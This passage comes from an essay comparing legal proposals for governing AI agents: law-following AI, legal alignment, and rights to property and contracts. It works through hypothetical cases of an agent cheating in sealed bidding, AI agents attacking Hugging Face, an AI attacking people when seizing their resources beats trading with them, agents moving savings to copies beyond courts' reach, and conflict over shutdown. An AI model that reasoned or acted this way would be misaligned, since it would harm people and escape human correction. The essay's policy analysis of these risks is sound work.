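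Rights would also give AI systems something to lose. *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) argues that courts could then use fines to deter them from, for example, buying weapons. Suppose the bidding agent earned a 10% commission and had $2 million in savings. The password would be worth $70,000 to it on average, but a 5% chance of losing its savings would cost it $100,000 on average, so it would bid honestly. Fines work only if the agent wants money and can't move its savings to a copy beyond the court's reach. A fine would do little to deter an agent that only wanted to pass a test, like most of those that attacked Hugging Face.

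### How long AI would need people

The argument depends on people having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein answer that people could be worse than AI at every task and still be worth trading with. Suppose an AI could use a day of computing time to design 100 drugs or run 10 clinical trials, while a group of people could design one drug or run one trial. The AI gives up 10 drug designs for each trial it runs, but the people give up only one. The people therefore have what economists call a comparative advantage in running trials, and both sides gain if the people run them in exchange for, say, five designs per trial.

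But comparative advantage shows only that trading is better than not trading, not that it is better than taking what the other side has. Suppose an AI could defeat people easily and use their land and power plants itself, so that a successful attack was worth 20 to it instead of 4. Peace with trade would still be worth only 8, and the AI would attack even though people had something useful to sell.

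Human work might also become worth less than the resources that people need to live. Farmers gave up most of their horses after tractors arrived because the horses' work was worth less than it cost to keep them, even if they were still relatively good at some jobs.

Salib and Goldstein limit their argument to systems of "moderate power", roughly at human level with wide margins on either side. They accept that a much stronger system might need nothing from people and have nothing to fear from them. They think comparative advantage could keep people useful to AI for a long time, but an AI that can easily take what it wants may stop cooperating well before people have nothing to offer. Trade would also make the AI richer. They reply that the law could forbid it to do especially dangerous things, such as improving its own design, and that it would then have wealth to lose if it disobeyed. That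 reply is reasonable as long as courts can still take the wealth away.

### What each proposal would require

The proposals are compatible, and Salib contributed to the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In the bidding case, they would make different demands:

| | Agent | Developer | Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law-following AI | Recognises that using the password is probably illegal and refuses, whatever the firm wants | Trains and tests the agent to refuse | Decides whether the agent broke a duty, and what counts as intent in software |
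| Legal alignment | Also respects the purpose of sealed bidding | Tests for hidden violations and loopholes | Keeps the law understandable to people, even if AI helps to write it |
| Contract and property rights | Weighs the gain against its own savings and future deals | Gives up some control over the agent and its earnings | Identifies which copies form one legal person, hears its claims and collects its fines |

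Law-following AI requires the least from courts and could begin with AI agents used by governments, using tests that developers can improve over time. Giving AI agents property rights would be a much larger change and harder to reverse, because the agents would own things and have a strong interest in keeping them.

### Whether legal personality would shield developers

Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, concludes that most legal systems could make AI systems legal persons, as they already do companies, but that all of them should refrain for now. Businesses don't need AI systems to have this status, since American law already recognises contracts that software makes on someone's behalf. Legal personhood could also let developers escape blame. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car, which might have no assets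 to pay damages. Chesterman would instead make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require companies to set money aside for possible harm.

This objection has little force against O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal, because their legal actors aren't legal persons, and developers and users would have their own duty to make sure agents follow the law. It is a more serious problem for Salib and Goldstein. The bidding agent's $2 million might not cover the losses of the firms it cheated, let alone the damage from a major cyberattack. Legislators could make developers pay whatever the agent couldn't. But a developer that has to pay an agent's debts will want the power to shut it down, and Salib and Goldstein expect the threat of shutdown to cause the conflict.
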